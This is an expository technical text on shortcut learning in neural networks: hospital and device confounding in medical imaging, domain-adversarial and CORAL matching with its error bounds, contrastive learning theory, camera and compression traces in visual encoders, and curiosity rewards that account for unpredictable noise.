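### How the network recognized the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95 percent of the NIH images, 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6 percent of the Indiana images. They then divided NIH images into 49 regions. On average, 36 of these regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty. The corners were especially informative, partly because technicians place metal tokens there to mark the patient's left or right side.

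Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 percent on the wards and 32.8 percent in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colors. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterward.

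A network that can recognize which hospital an X-ray came from does not necessarily use that information to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
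|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on the training hospitals, but its scores on Indiana did not improve. They fell, though Indiana had so few cases that the confidence intervals overlap. The experiment is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, and weaker evidence that this made them worse at recognizing pneumonia elsewhere.

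Part of the original difference in rates came from the labels. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Testing at other hospitals does not reveal shortcuts that exist at all of them. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

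### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients and often combined them with older images of other people. If every positive image comes from one collection and every negative image from another, a network can get a perfect score by recognizing which collection an image came from. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) call this worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained several networks on a dataset built like those used for published COVID-19 detectors. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked, the networks did well on held-out images from the same dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospital systems.

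To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps often highlighted the side markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm, as well as the lungs or instead of them. They also used generative adversarial networks, which can redraw an X-ray to resemble those of the other class and so show which features separate the two. Janizek warned that a detector may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

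The researchers expected a dataset from a single region to be less confounded, but networks trained on such a dataset lost a similar amount of accuracy on data from elsewhere. One of the detectors they examined, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether any doctor used it for diagnosis.

### Fingerprints of individual devices

Two devices of the same model can leave different traces. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves to map properties such as blood oxygenation. They used calf images of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease and 142 healthy people, taken with two devices of the same model. One device left streaks from broken sensors and rings from electrical interference. Every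 eighth sensor on the other device responded slightly too early.

Bender and colleagues corrected these faults in five steps, which made the images from the two devices look much more alike, but a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. When they cropped the images to 3 by 3 millimeter squares, about 1 percent of the original area, the AUC was 0.98 with six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

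They then trained networks to detect the disease on sets of 96 people, half of them patients and half healthy, with 48 images from each device. Only the correlation between device and disease varied. At a correlation of 0, when both devices had equal numbers of patients, the networks did about equally well on each. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, where one device supplied images of 30 of the 48 patients and 18 of the 48 healthy people. At a correlation of 1, the networks' predictions depended on the device alone. The networks were prone to use the device because the disease was hard to see, with an AUC of about 0.77.

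An ordinary test set hides this bias if it has the same correlation as the training set. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of patients that a network detects on each device. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, and of images per device, the overall share detected at correlation φ is

(1 + φ)/2 · s₁ + (1 − φ)/2 · s₂

A network that detects 90 percent of patients on the first device and 50 percent on the second would detect 80 percent overall at φ = 0.5 and 60 percent at φ = −0.5. Bender and colleagues used such formulas and one balanced test set to calculate performance at every correlation.

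Balancing the training data prevented the bias but required discarding images from an already small dataset. It also left information about the device in the network's early layers. That did no visible harm here, but it could if someone reused the encoder for another task. The two devices were different versions of the same model, so differences between identical devices may be smaller.

### Finding likely shortcuts before training

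Bender and colleagues borrow the terms utility and detectability from *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper uses them in G-AUDIT, a procedure that searches a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The utility of an attribute, such as the hospital or the patient's age, measures how much knowing it reduces uncertainty about the label. Its detectability measures how well a network can recover it from the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high, since a model cannot use an attribute that leaves no trace in its input.

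When the disease affects the image, a network might guess the hospital by recognizing the disease, so the hospital could seem detectable even if it left no trace of its own in the image. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on healthy and diseased cases. They do not separate the cases when the input causes the outcome, because the outcome may then be a collider, as in the film review example.

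They applied the procedure to ISIC 2019, a dataset of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignancy as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The patients' attributes ranked below the year and size of the image, which can reveal the camera or the clinic. Drenkow and colleagues had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred the original size from other traces. Mathias Unberath, one of the developers, explained in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) how such a link can arise. If a cancer clinic and a general clinic use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often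 photographs lesions beside a ruler, a model can associate both the camera and the ruler with cancer.

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how often it agreed with the label. When the mark was about as informative as the year or image size, reversing its relation to the label in the test set lowered the AUC by about 0.2. This estimates the worst case, because the mark is always visible and the correlation reverses completely. The audit covers only recorded attributes, and a doctor still has to judge whether a flagged attribute is a legitimate clue.

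### Training an encoder against a source classifier

If correcting the images leaves traces and balancing wastes data, a training objective might remove the information about the source instead. Ganin and colleagues introduced the best-known such method, domain-adversarial training, in 2016. The network, called DANN, has three parts: an encoder, a label head that predicts the disease from the representation, and a source head that predicts the hospital from the same representation. Each training step works as follows:

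1. The encoder turns a batch of X-rays from all the hospitals into representations.
2. The label head predicts the disease. The label head and the encoder both change in the direction that lowers the label loss.
3. The source head predicts the hospital and changes in the direction that lowers the source loss.
4. The gradient of the source loss also passes back to the encoder, but with its sign reversed and multiplied by a constant λ. The encoder therefore changes in the direction that raises the source loss.

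The two sides have opposing objectives:

encoder and label head: minimize (label loss) − λ · (source loss)

source head: minimize (source loss)

If the source head relies on a metal token in the corner, the reversed gradient weakens the encoder's response to the token. The source head then shifts to another trace, and the encoder's response to that trace weakens too. With equal numbers of images from two hospitals, the process has succeeded when the source head is right only half the time and its cross-entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the source head is powerful enough to detect any difference, the representation then has the same distribution in both hospitals. If the source head is weak, a better classifier might still identify the hospital.

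The source head can predict any recorded nuisance variable. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) applied the method to the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. This direction can indicate how ill a patient is, because hospitals often use a different one for patients who cannot stand. Its model predicted pneumonia at outside hospitals better than both a standard model and earlier methods of handling confounders.

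CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is a simpler relative that Sun and Saenko published in 2016. It needs no source head. Let C₁ and C₂ be the covariance matrices of the representation in two hospitals, which record how much each of its d entries varies and how each pair varies together. The version for neural networks adds to the label loss a multiple of

(1/(4d²)) · Σ (difference between corresponding entries of C₁ and C₂)²

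This penalty is easier to minimize than an objective with two opposing sides, but it compares less of the distribution. Suppose one entry of the representation is 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pneumonia rate. If two hospitals have rates of 30 and 1 percent, the variances are 0.21 and 0.01, so CORAL penalizes the entry. If the rates are 30 and 70 percent, both variances are 0.21 and the penalty is zero, although the distributions differ greatly.

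### Why matching fails when disease rates differ

That entry is a perfect diagnosis, so penalizing it is a mistake. DANN has the same problem, because the disease helps predict the hospital. If two hospitals supply the same number of images and have pneumonia rates of 30 and 1 percent, 97 percent of the images with pneumonia come from the first. A source head can use signs of pneumonia to predict the hospital, and the reversed gradient then removes those signs from the representation.

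Complete success at matching puts a lower bound on the error. Suppose that the representation has the same distribution in both hospitals. Any fixed rule based on it then gives a positive diagnosis to the same share q of patients in each. A hospital's error rate is the share of false positives plus the share of false negatives, and this sum is at least as large as the difference between the two. That difference equals the gap between q and the true disease rate. Therefore

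error₁ + error₂ ≥ |q − 0.30| + |q − 0.01| ≥ 0.29

If q is 1 percent, the rule misses at least 29 pneumonia cases per 100 patients at the first hospital. If q is 30 percent, it gives at least 29 false alarms per 100 patients at the second. For any q in between, the two error rates still add up to at least 29 points. Diagnosing nobody with pneumonia would produce error rates of 30 and 1 percent, a total of 31 points, so a perfectly matched representation can reduce that total by at most 2 points. At the pneumonia rates of Mount Sinai and NIH, the minimum total is 33 points.

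In 2019 Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this result that also covers imperfect matching. In the example, if the two shares of positive diagnoses can differ by 5 points, the errors must still sum to at least 24 points. The bound assumes that both hospitals use the same decision rule. It could be avoided if the encoder recorded how each X-ray ranks among those from its own hospital and each hospital had a separate threshold. But the encoder would have to detect which hospital each X-ray came from, and the right threshold for a new hospital would depend on that hospital's unknown disease rate.

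### Matching within each label

The fix is to match representations across hospitals separately for patients with pneumonia and patients without it, rather than for all patients together. DANN does this with a separate source head for each label, and CORAL does it with separate covariance matrices. Signs of pneumonia then no longer help to identify the hospital, because everyone in a comparison has the same diagnosis.

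A rule based on such a representation has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in every hospital, but the share of patients it diagnoses with the disease can vary. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it would diagnose 30.5 percent of patients at the first hospital and 5.9 percent at the second. A perfect diagnosis also satisfies the condition. Bender and colleagues use the same condition to define fairness between devices. Whether the condition is appropriate depends on the causal direction, which here runs from the disease to the image.

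Matching within labels requires diagnoses from every hospital and enough cases with each label. If 1 percent of X-rays show pneumonia, a set of 1,000 contains only about 10 cases, too few to estimate the distribution of a long representation. Matching is impossible in the COVID-19 data because each label occurs in only one collection. Janizek told the Allen School that the available techniques do not work when the outcome and the data source coincide perfectly.

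The labels must also mean the same thing at every hospital. If one hospital counts possible pneumonia as positive and another only definite pneumonia, the two positive groups differ medically, and matching them removes real signs of the disease. The same happens if one hospital's patients are more severely ill.

### Recent tests with spurious features

Matching methods are most attractive when a new hospital has images but no diagnoses, which is also when the repair is hardest to apply. Learning from labeled source data and unlabeled target data is called unsupervised domain adaptation. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on datasets with a known shortcut. In each dataset, three of the four combinations of label and spurious feature formed the source, and the fourth, a minority group,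 was the target. The table gives accuracy on the target.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the source data | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CDAN | 46.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| MK-MMD | 45.1% | 27.7% | 2.8% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |

CDAN is a variant of DANN whose source head also receives the predicted label, and MK-MMD penalizes a more general distance between distributions than CORAL does. Every method in the table did worse than ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, except that CORAL did better on Waterbirds by a margin within the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues explain that these methods mainly match the overall distribution of inputs, and may align backgrounds or colors instead of the features that determine the label.

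The lower bound on error suggests another reason. All 56 target images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land, while only 22 percent of the source images show waterbirds. If the encoder matched the two distributions perfectly and the classifier made no errors on the source, the classifier would label only 22 percent of the target images correctly. DANN's 35.8 percent exceeds this only because its matching or its source accuracy was imperfect. Few hospitals differ this much in their label proportions, so the test is an extreme case of the failure.

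CDAN tries to match source and target examples with the same label, but without target labels it has to rely on predicted ones. ERM misclassified about half of the waterbirds on land, so many of the predicted labels would have been wrong, and CDAN would have matched waterbirds to landbirds.

The same methods often helped when the classes were balanced. Kim and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on digits from postal envelopes, with 100 unlabeled envelope images of each digit available for adaptation. Accuracy rose from 63.4 percent with ERM to 82.0 percent with DANN and 90.4 percent with CORAL, but MK-MMD did not improve on ERM.

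Their own method fits classifiers to ten random subsamples of the source data, uses mixtures of the classifiers' predictions as provisional labels for the target images, and trains against the least favorable mixture. It does not match distributions. When they tuned it on a few labeled target images, it reached 87.3 percent on Waterbirds and 85.0 percent on CelebA. Without those images, it reached 83.3 and 76.0 percent. On Colored MNIST it reached only 7.5 percent even with this tuning, while Group DRO with labeled target images in its training data reached 73.1 percent.

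## Contrastive learning and encoders that record the camera

Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning, which trains encoders on unlabeled data so that a small classifier can later use their output for many tasks. Unlike domain-adversarial training, it does not need a record of which hospital each image came from. People alter the training images, and the objective rewards the encoder for giving the same output regardless of the alteration. By choosing the alterations, called augmentations, they choose what the encoder should ignore.

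Each training step takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies of each, called views. A typical view is a random crop with randomly changed colors and some blur. The encoder turns each view into a representation, which is then scaled to length 1. Training moves the representations of an image's two views closer together and away from those of other images.

### The InfoNCE loss

Let v be the representation of one view, v⁺ that of its partner, and v₁⁻ to vₘ⁻ those of views of m other images, called negatives. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

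−ln [ exp(v·v⁺/τ) / (exp(v·v⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(v·vᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

The product v·v⁺ measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The numerator grows as the partner gets closer, and the sum in the denominator grows as the other images get closer. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the partner out of all m + 1 candidates, which makes InfoNCE a cross-entropy loss. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much weight the most similar negatives get.

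Suppose a view of a cow has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner, 0.7 with a photograph of another cow and −0.2 with a photograph of a car. At τ = 0.5 the three exponentials are 4.95, 4.06 and 0.67, so the partner's probability is 4.95/9.68 = 0.51 and the loss is 0.67. The loss pushes the other cow away 6 times as hard as the car, and at τ = 0.1 it would push about 8,100 times as hard. Lowering the similarity with the other cow to 0.2 would reduce the loss at τ = 0.5 to 0.36.

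The negatives keep the encoder from giving every image the same output. An encoder that did so would make all similarities equal to 1, and its loss in this example would be ln 3, or 1.10. Methods without negatives, including those that predict in representation space, need another way to prevent this.

### Matching crops by color

Color proportions are usually more alike in two crops of one photograph than in crops of different photographs. An encoder can therefore match crops by computing a color histogram, a count of how often each color occurs. If such an encoder gave partners a similarity of 0.98 and each of two other images a similarity of 0.3, its loss at τ = 0.1 would be about 0.002. Further training would barely change it, although it could not recognize objects. Unlike the shortcuts in earlier sections, this one doesn't depend on a correlation with a label, because the training uses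 no labels.

SimCLR, a contrastive method from 2020, prevents this by separately varying the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each view, and sometimes turning a view gray. The color histograms of two views of the same image then no longer match. If their similarity fell to 0.3, like that of the other images, the loss would rise to 1.10, and the encoder would have to find something else that the views share, such as shape.

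Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) show the effect in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a cow, and trained encoders with different augmentations, then tried to predict each property of the scene from the representation. The first column below gives the share of objects classified correctly (guessing gives 0.14), and the others give R².

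| Augmentation | Object class | Background hue | Object position | Spotlight position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Color changes | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Small crops and color changes | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

With small crops alone, the encoder recorded the background color perfectly and the object not at all. Adding color changes reversed this.

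### The content-style theorem

In the same paper, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove what this kind of training retains under ideal conditions. They write an image as x = f(c, s), where the content c is everything that augmentation never changes and the style s is everything it may change. A view of the image is then x̃ = f(c, s̃), with the same content and a new style. The theorem concerns any smooth encoder g that minimizes

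E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average squared distance between the representations of an image and its altered view. H is entropy, which is highest when the representations spread evenly over the available space. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this form as the number of negatives grows, because its numerator aligns the views and its denominator spreads the images out.

According to the theorem, the resulting representation is an invertible function of the content alone. It keeps everything about c and depends on s in no other way. The proof makes these assumptions:

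- The function f is smooth and invertible, so that each image determines its own content and style.
- Content and style vary continuously, and essentially every combination of their values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new values cover a range around the old one.
- The representation has as many dimensions as the content, and training reaches the true minimum with unlimited data.

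The argument starts from an encoder that ignores style and spreads content evenly over the output space. This encoder achieves the minimum distance between views, which is zero, and the maximum entropy, so every other minimizer must achieve both too. If a minimizer depended on style anywhere, some alterations would change its output and the distance would exceed zero. If it gave different contents the same output, its outputs could not fill the space evenly.

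Content and style may be correlated. Even if cows stand on grass in 99 percent of the photographs, an encoder will discard the grass if the augmentations change it. But the second assumption rules out a perfect correlation, in which no photograph shows a cow without grass.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, the representation predicted content with an R² of at least 0.98. It predicted style with an R² of 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content, since knowing the content then reveals much of the style. The experiment with rendered objects fits the theorem less well. Crops alter the position of the spotlight in the image, yet the representation from the encoder trained with small crops and color changes predicted that position with an R² of 0.93. This may be because the representation had more dimensions than the content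 needed. In the simulations, an encoder with extra dimensions used them for style.

### Nuisances left alone and information thrown away

Under the theorem, any nuisance that the augmentations leave unchanged counts as content, and the entropy term rewards the encoder for recording it. On Waterbirds, for example, crops and color changes leave water or forest visible behind the bird in both views.

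Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, therefore change the background itself. They cut out each bird with a segmentation model, use an image generator to make four new backgrounds, and treat two versions of the same bird as partners. After this contrastive stage, they train the network with Group DRO. Adding the contrastive stage to training on the generated images raised worst-group accuracy from 89.6 to 92.5 percent. This is no real advance on last-layer retraining, which scored 92.3 percent in their comparison and needs no image generator.

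The opposite mistake is to alter something that a later task needs. An encoder trained to ignore color is poorly suited to telling ripe tomatoes from green ones. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) reports that color changes somewhat improved classification of northern lights images but made the representations worse for clustering and other tasks, so the researchers left out the color changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care with medical images, where a seemingly harmless alteration may remove a sign of disease.

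### Features that the loss allows an encoder to drop

The theorem does not explain why the encoder trained on small crops lost the object's class. Cropping does not change the class, so the class should count as content. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, show that an encoder can suppress such a feature even when it minimizes InfoNCE. They define a feature as suppressed if the encoder's outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value.

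Suppose an image has two independent features, such as color and shape, each spread evenly over the sphere that holds the representations. An encoder that outputs only the color gives partners identical representations and spreads the images evenly over the sphere. With unlimited negatives, no encoder can have a lower loss. An encoder that outputs only the shape has the same loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either feature or require the encoder to record both.

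This is compatible with the content-style theorem because the two results make different assumptions about the representation's capacity. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give it enough dimensions for all the content, while in Robinson and colleagues' setting a single feature is enough to fill the sphere. When von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated a representation with too few dimensions, it encoded only a mixture of part of the content.

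To see whether suppression happens in practice, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that varied in color, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss recorded color better, but shape and texture worse. In a second dataset, they pasted handwritten digits over photographs of objects, and encoders with a lower loss tended to recognize the digits better and the objects worse. A falling training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the representation is becoming more useful.

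When the matching task was made harder, by using a low temperature or choosing negatives that resemble the original view, the encoders learned shape and texture but recorded color less well. Robinson and colleagues prove a result for the extreme case in which all the negatives have the same color as the original view. Color then cannot help to find the partner, and every encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses it.

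Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the task harder without removing any feature from the images. It shifts the partner's representation away from v by a small amount ε and shifts each negative toward v by the same amount:

v⁺ → v⁺ − εv and vᵢ⁻ → vᵢ⁻ + εv

Of all shifts of that size, these raise the loss most. Since v has length 1, they lower the partner's similarity by ε and raise each negative's by ε, which takes two lines of code. Training minimizes the average of the losses with and without the shifts. For the color-histogram encoder described above, shifts of ε = 0.1 raise the loss from 0.002 to 0.016, so recording shape as well can lower the loss by more than it could without the shifts.

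With the same ε, the method improved prediction of color, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, accuracy rose from 80.4 to at most 81.1 percent. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, the R² for one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but predictions of some other outcomes did not improve significantly. The method also cannot distinguish useful features from nuisances, so it may help an encoder record both.

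### Testing encoders for traces of the camera

Two crops of one photograph come from the same camera and the same compressed file. The camera and the compression both leave faint traces in the pixels, as hospital scanners do. These traces are content in the theorem's sense unless an augmentation destroys them.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for these traces in 47 published encoders. Twelve were self-supervised, including the DINO and DINOv2 models, and 11 were trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The other 24 were image-text models such as CLIP, which are trained to match each image with its caption instead of a second view.

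The first test concerned JPEG compression, which makes files smaller by discarding fine detail. Ramos and colleagues recompressed ImageNet photographs with one of six settings, chosen at random, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the setting from the frozen encoder's output. With the best image-text models, the classifier was right more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing, although people often can't see the differences between the settings. Accuracy was also high for some supervised models and generally lowest for the self-supervised ones.

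Cameras are harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras. If birds mostly appear in pictures taken with long lenses, a classifier could guess the lens by recognizing a bird. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera data, kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate, and masked the center of each image, leaving only a thin border. In the version presented at the ICCV conference, the mask covered 90 percent of the image. Most image-text models still identified smartphone pictures with more than 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, while self-supervised models recovered much less about the camera.

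A later correction weakens that contrast. The original procedure masked the images before cropping, which could leave some encoders with less of the border than others. In the revised paper, Ramos and colleagues masked 95 percent of each image after cropping, so that every encoder received the same border. Self-supervised models then also predicted camera properties well above chance, and did best on some of them. Image-text models still tended to do better. All of them identified the manufacturer, one of nine, more than 20 percent of the time, and some exceeded 30 percent, while no self-supervised model did.

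### When the traces agree or conflict with the label

As with hospital traces, an encoder that records compression need not rely on it. To measure the effect on object recognition, Ramos and colleagues classified each test photograph by a vote among the ten training photographs with the most similar representations. They varied only the compression of the training images:

| Training images with the same compression as the test image | Effect on accuracy |
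|---|---|
| All of them | Baseline |
| None of them | Usually slightly lower |
| Only those of the correct class | Higher |
| Only those of the wrong classes | Lower |

The last two effects were large for many image-text models and very small for self-supervised ones. For one photograph and one image-text model, 4 of the 10 nearest images had the correct class at baseline. That count rose to 8 when compression agreed with the class and fell to 2 when the two conflicted.

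An ordinary robustness test would measure the second row, which shows little sign of a problem. Suppose sharing a compression setting adds 0.05 to the similarity of two images, and before this addition the nearest image of the correct class scores 0.03 higher than the nearest wrong one. If all the training images have the same setting, they all gain 0.05 or none do, and their order stays the same. If only the wrong one shares the test image's setting, it becomes the more similar of the two. The last two rows are extreme cases because they require a separate training set for each test image, but a collection that mixes sources could produce a similar effect for some photographs.

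Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then tested how well encoders could find the second picture given the first. Every encoder did worse when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. The gap was largest for image-text models, one of which fell from near-perfect retrieval to below 85 percent. The difference can't come from the subject, because both pictures show the same thing.

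### Stronger augmentation

Unlike most CLIP-type models, self-supervised models train with heavy augmentation. The supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* tests whether this explains the difference by comparing image-text models trained on 15 million captioned photographs with and without DINOv2's color changes, grayscale conversion and blur. The augmentations made compression, sharpening and resizing much harder to predict and greatly reduced their influence on object recognition. The augmentations reduced the traces of the camera less, and less consistently.

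Lack of augmentation does not fully explain this, however. SigLIP, another family of image-text models, records less of this information than CLIP, although it does not use heavy augmentation either. Ramos and colleagues could not pinpoint the cause, partly because the training data for many of these models was private.

### Correlations in the training data

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, traces the problem to correlations between how people take or process pictures and what the pictures show. In LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, photographs about football have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and pictures of birds differ from pictures of kitchens in exposure time. A model can use such differences to help predict a label or caption.

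To test this, Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class. They recompressed each training image with its class's setting with probability p and with a random setting otherwise, then trained a standard network. At p = 0, when compression carried no information about the class, the network's representation predicted the compression setting barely better than chance. The pixels contained traces of compression, but retaining them would not have helped the network classify the images. As p rose, the representation predicted the setting more accurately, and conflicting compression interfered more with object recognition. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images with the same correlation, as expected if the network used compression as a shortcut.

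The network also became better at detecting resizing and the make of the camera, which the experiment had not linked to the classes. It had apparently learned to respond to faint pixel patterns in general. This generality also helps in correcting the problem, since measures aimed at compression reduced sensitivity to other traces as well. An earlier study of visible shortcuts, by contrast, had found that suppressing one could strengthen others.

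Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION for image-text training, with camera settings and topics weakly, normally or strongly correlated. Stronger correlations made the trained models more susceptible to interference from camera traces and worse at recognizing objects. They had a less clear effect on how well the models' representations predicted the camera settings.

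These results support both explanations for the difference between CLIP and DINOv2, that camera traces help CLIP match images with captions and that weak augmentation leaves the traces intact. Self-supervised models train without captions, but Stojnić and colleagues point out that the traces can still help them match two views of one image.

### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two ways to fix a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. First, they added color changes, grayscale and blur during training. Second, they left the trained encoder unchanged and added a linear layer after it. They trained this layer against a classifier that predicted the compression setting, as in DANN, and used another term to keep the layer's output close to the original representation. Because they recompressed the images themselves, they could keep compression independent of the class, which avoided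 the problem that differing disease rates caused for DANN.

| Repair | Compression predicted | Camera make predicted | Objects recognized | Gap between agreeing and conflicting compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 points |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 points |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 points |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 points |

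Chance accuracy is 17 percent for compression and 11 percent for camera make, so some traces remain even with both repairs. Together they lower accuracy on ordinary images by 1.7 points. The gap in the last column was small before the repairs, and this network had less to gain than a typical image-text model.

Augmentation also raised the network's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4 to 30.0 percent, and on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 34.5 to 37.7 percent. Some of this gain is probably unrelated to cameras, because a network trained on gray images should be more accurate on sketches anyway. The added layer, which is a cleaner test, often helped the most sensitive encoders on such images but sometimes made DINOv2, which had few traces to remove, slightly worse.

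The traces are useful for some tasks. Networks that Stojnić and colleagues had trained with strong compression correlations were better than the ordinary network at telling AI-generated images from photographs. CLIP is also good at this, which they attribute partly to its sensitivity to faint pixel patterns. Generated images also contain such patterns. A network trained only on images from a generator, all saved with the same compression settings, still recorded compression about as well as one trained on ordinary ImageNet, which suggests that the generator had reproduced traces from its training photographs.

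## Predicting scenes that contain random screens and moving backgrounds

A world model predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and its chosen action. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can use a good world model to test a plan before acting. Training a world model, like contrastive learning, needs no labels, because the next frame of a video shows whether the prediction was right. But that frame includes everything in front of the camera, and much of it may be irrelevant to the agent, such as trees moving outside a window, which can change more pixels than a robot's arm does.

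### The noisy television

An agent that gathers its own training data has to decide where to go. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward for curiosity, equal to the world model's prediction error:

reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖

An agent rewarded for prediction error goes where its model has learned little, because the error is large there. As the model learns, the error falls and the agent moves on. This fails in front of a television that shows random static. One frame of static can't be used to predict the next, so the error never falls, and the agent stays because the reward doesn't distinguish error that learning can reduce from error that it can't.

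In a second paper that year, Schmidhuber based the reward on how much the error fell after one training step on the new observation. Static produces little improvement on average, but the improvement from a single step is a noisy measure of how much a model can still learn.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the total improvement on everything the agent has seen so far. Computing this directly would mean running the model on its whole history at every step, but most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error on one observation is 5 when the agent makes it, and later updates lower it to 4, then 2, then 1. The improvements of 1, 2 and 1 add up to 4, which is the first error minus the last. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, each visit therefore contributes

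error at the time of the visit − error on the same observation at the end of training

With enough training, the final error approaches the irreducible error, so the difference is the reducible part. The agent cannot know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. Each step works as follows:

1. The world model predicts the next observation and makes some error.
2. The world model trains on the actual observation.
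3. The critic learns to predict, from the state and action, the error that remains after this update.
4. The agent's reward is the error from step 1 minus the critic's estimate.

The critic has an easier task than the world model because it only has to learn how hard an observation is to predict. If it underestimates how hard static is to predict, the agent keeps returning to the static, and each visit gives the critic another example to learn from.

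Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell's pattern is fixed in one half of the grid and changes randomly at every visit in the other. A random pixel is either 0 or 1, so the best guess is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. Over 200 pixels, this gives an irreducible error of √(200 × 0.5²), or about 7.07. The table gives the error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

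| What the agent gets a reward for | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visiting cells it has rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random walk) | 2.35 |
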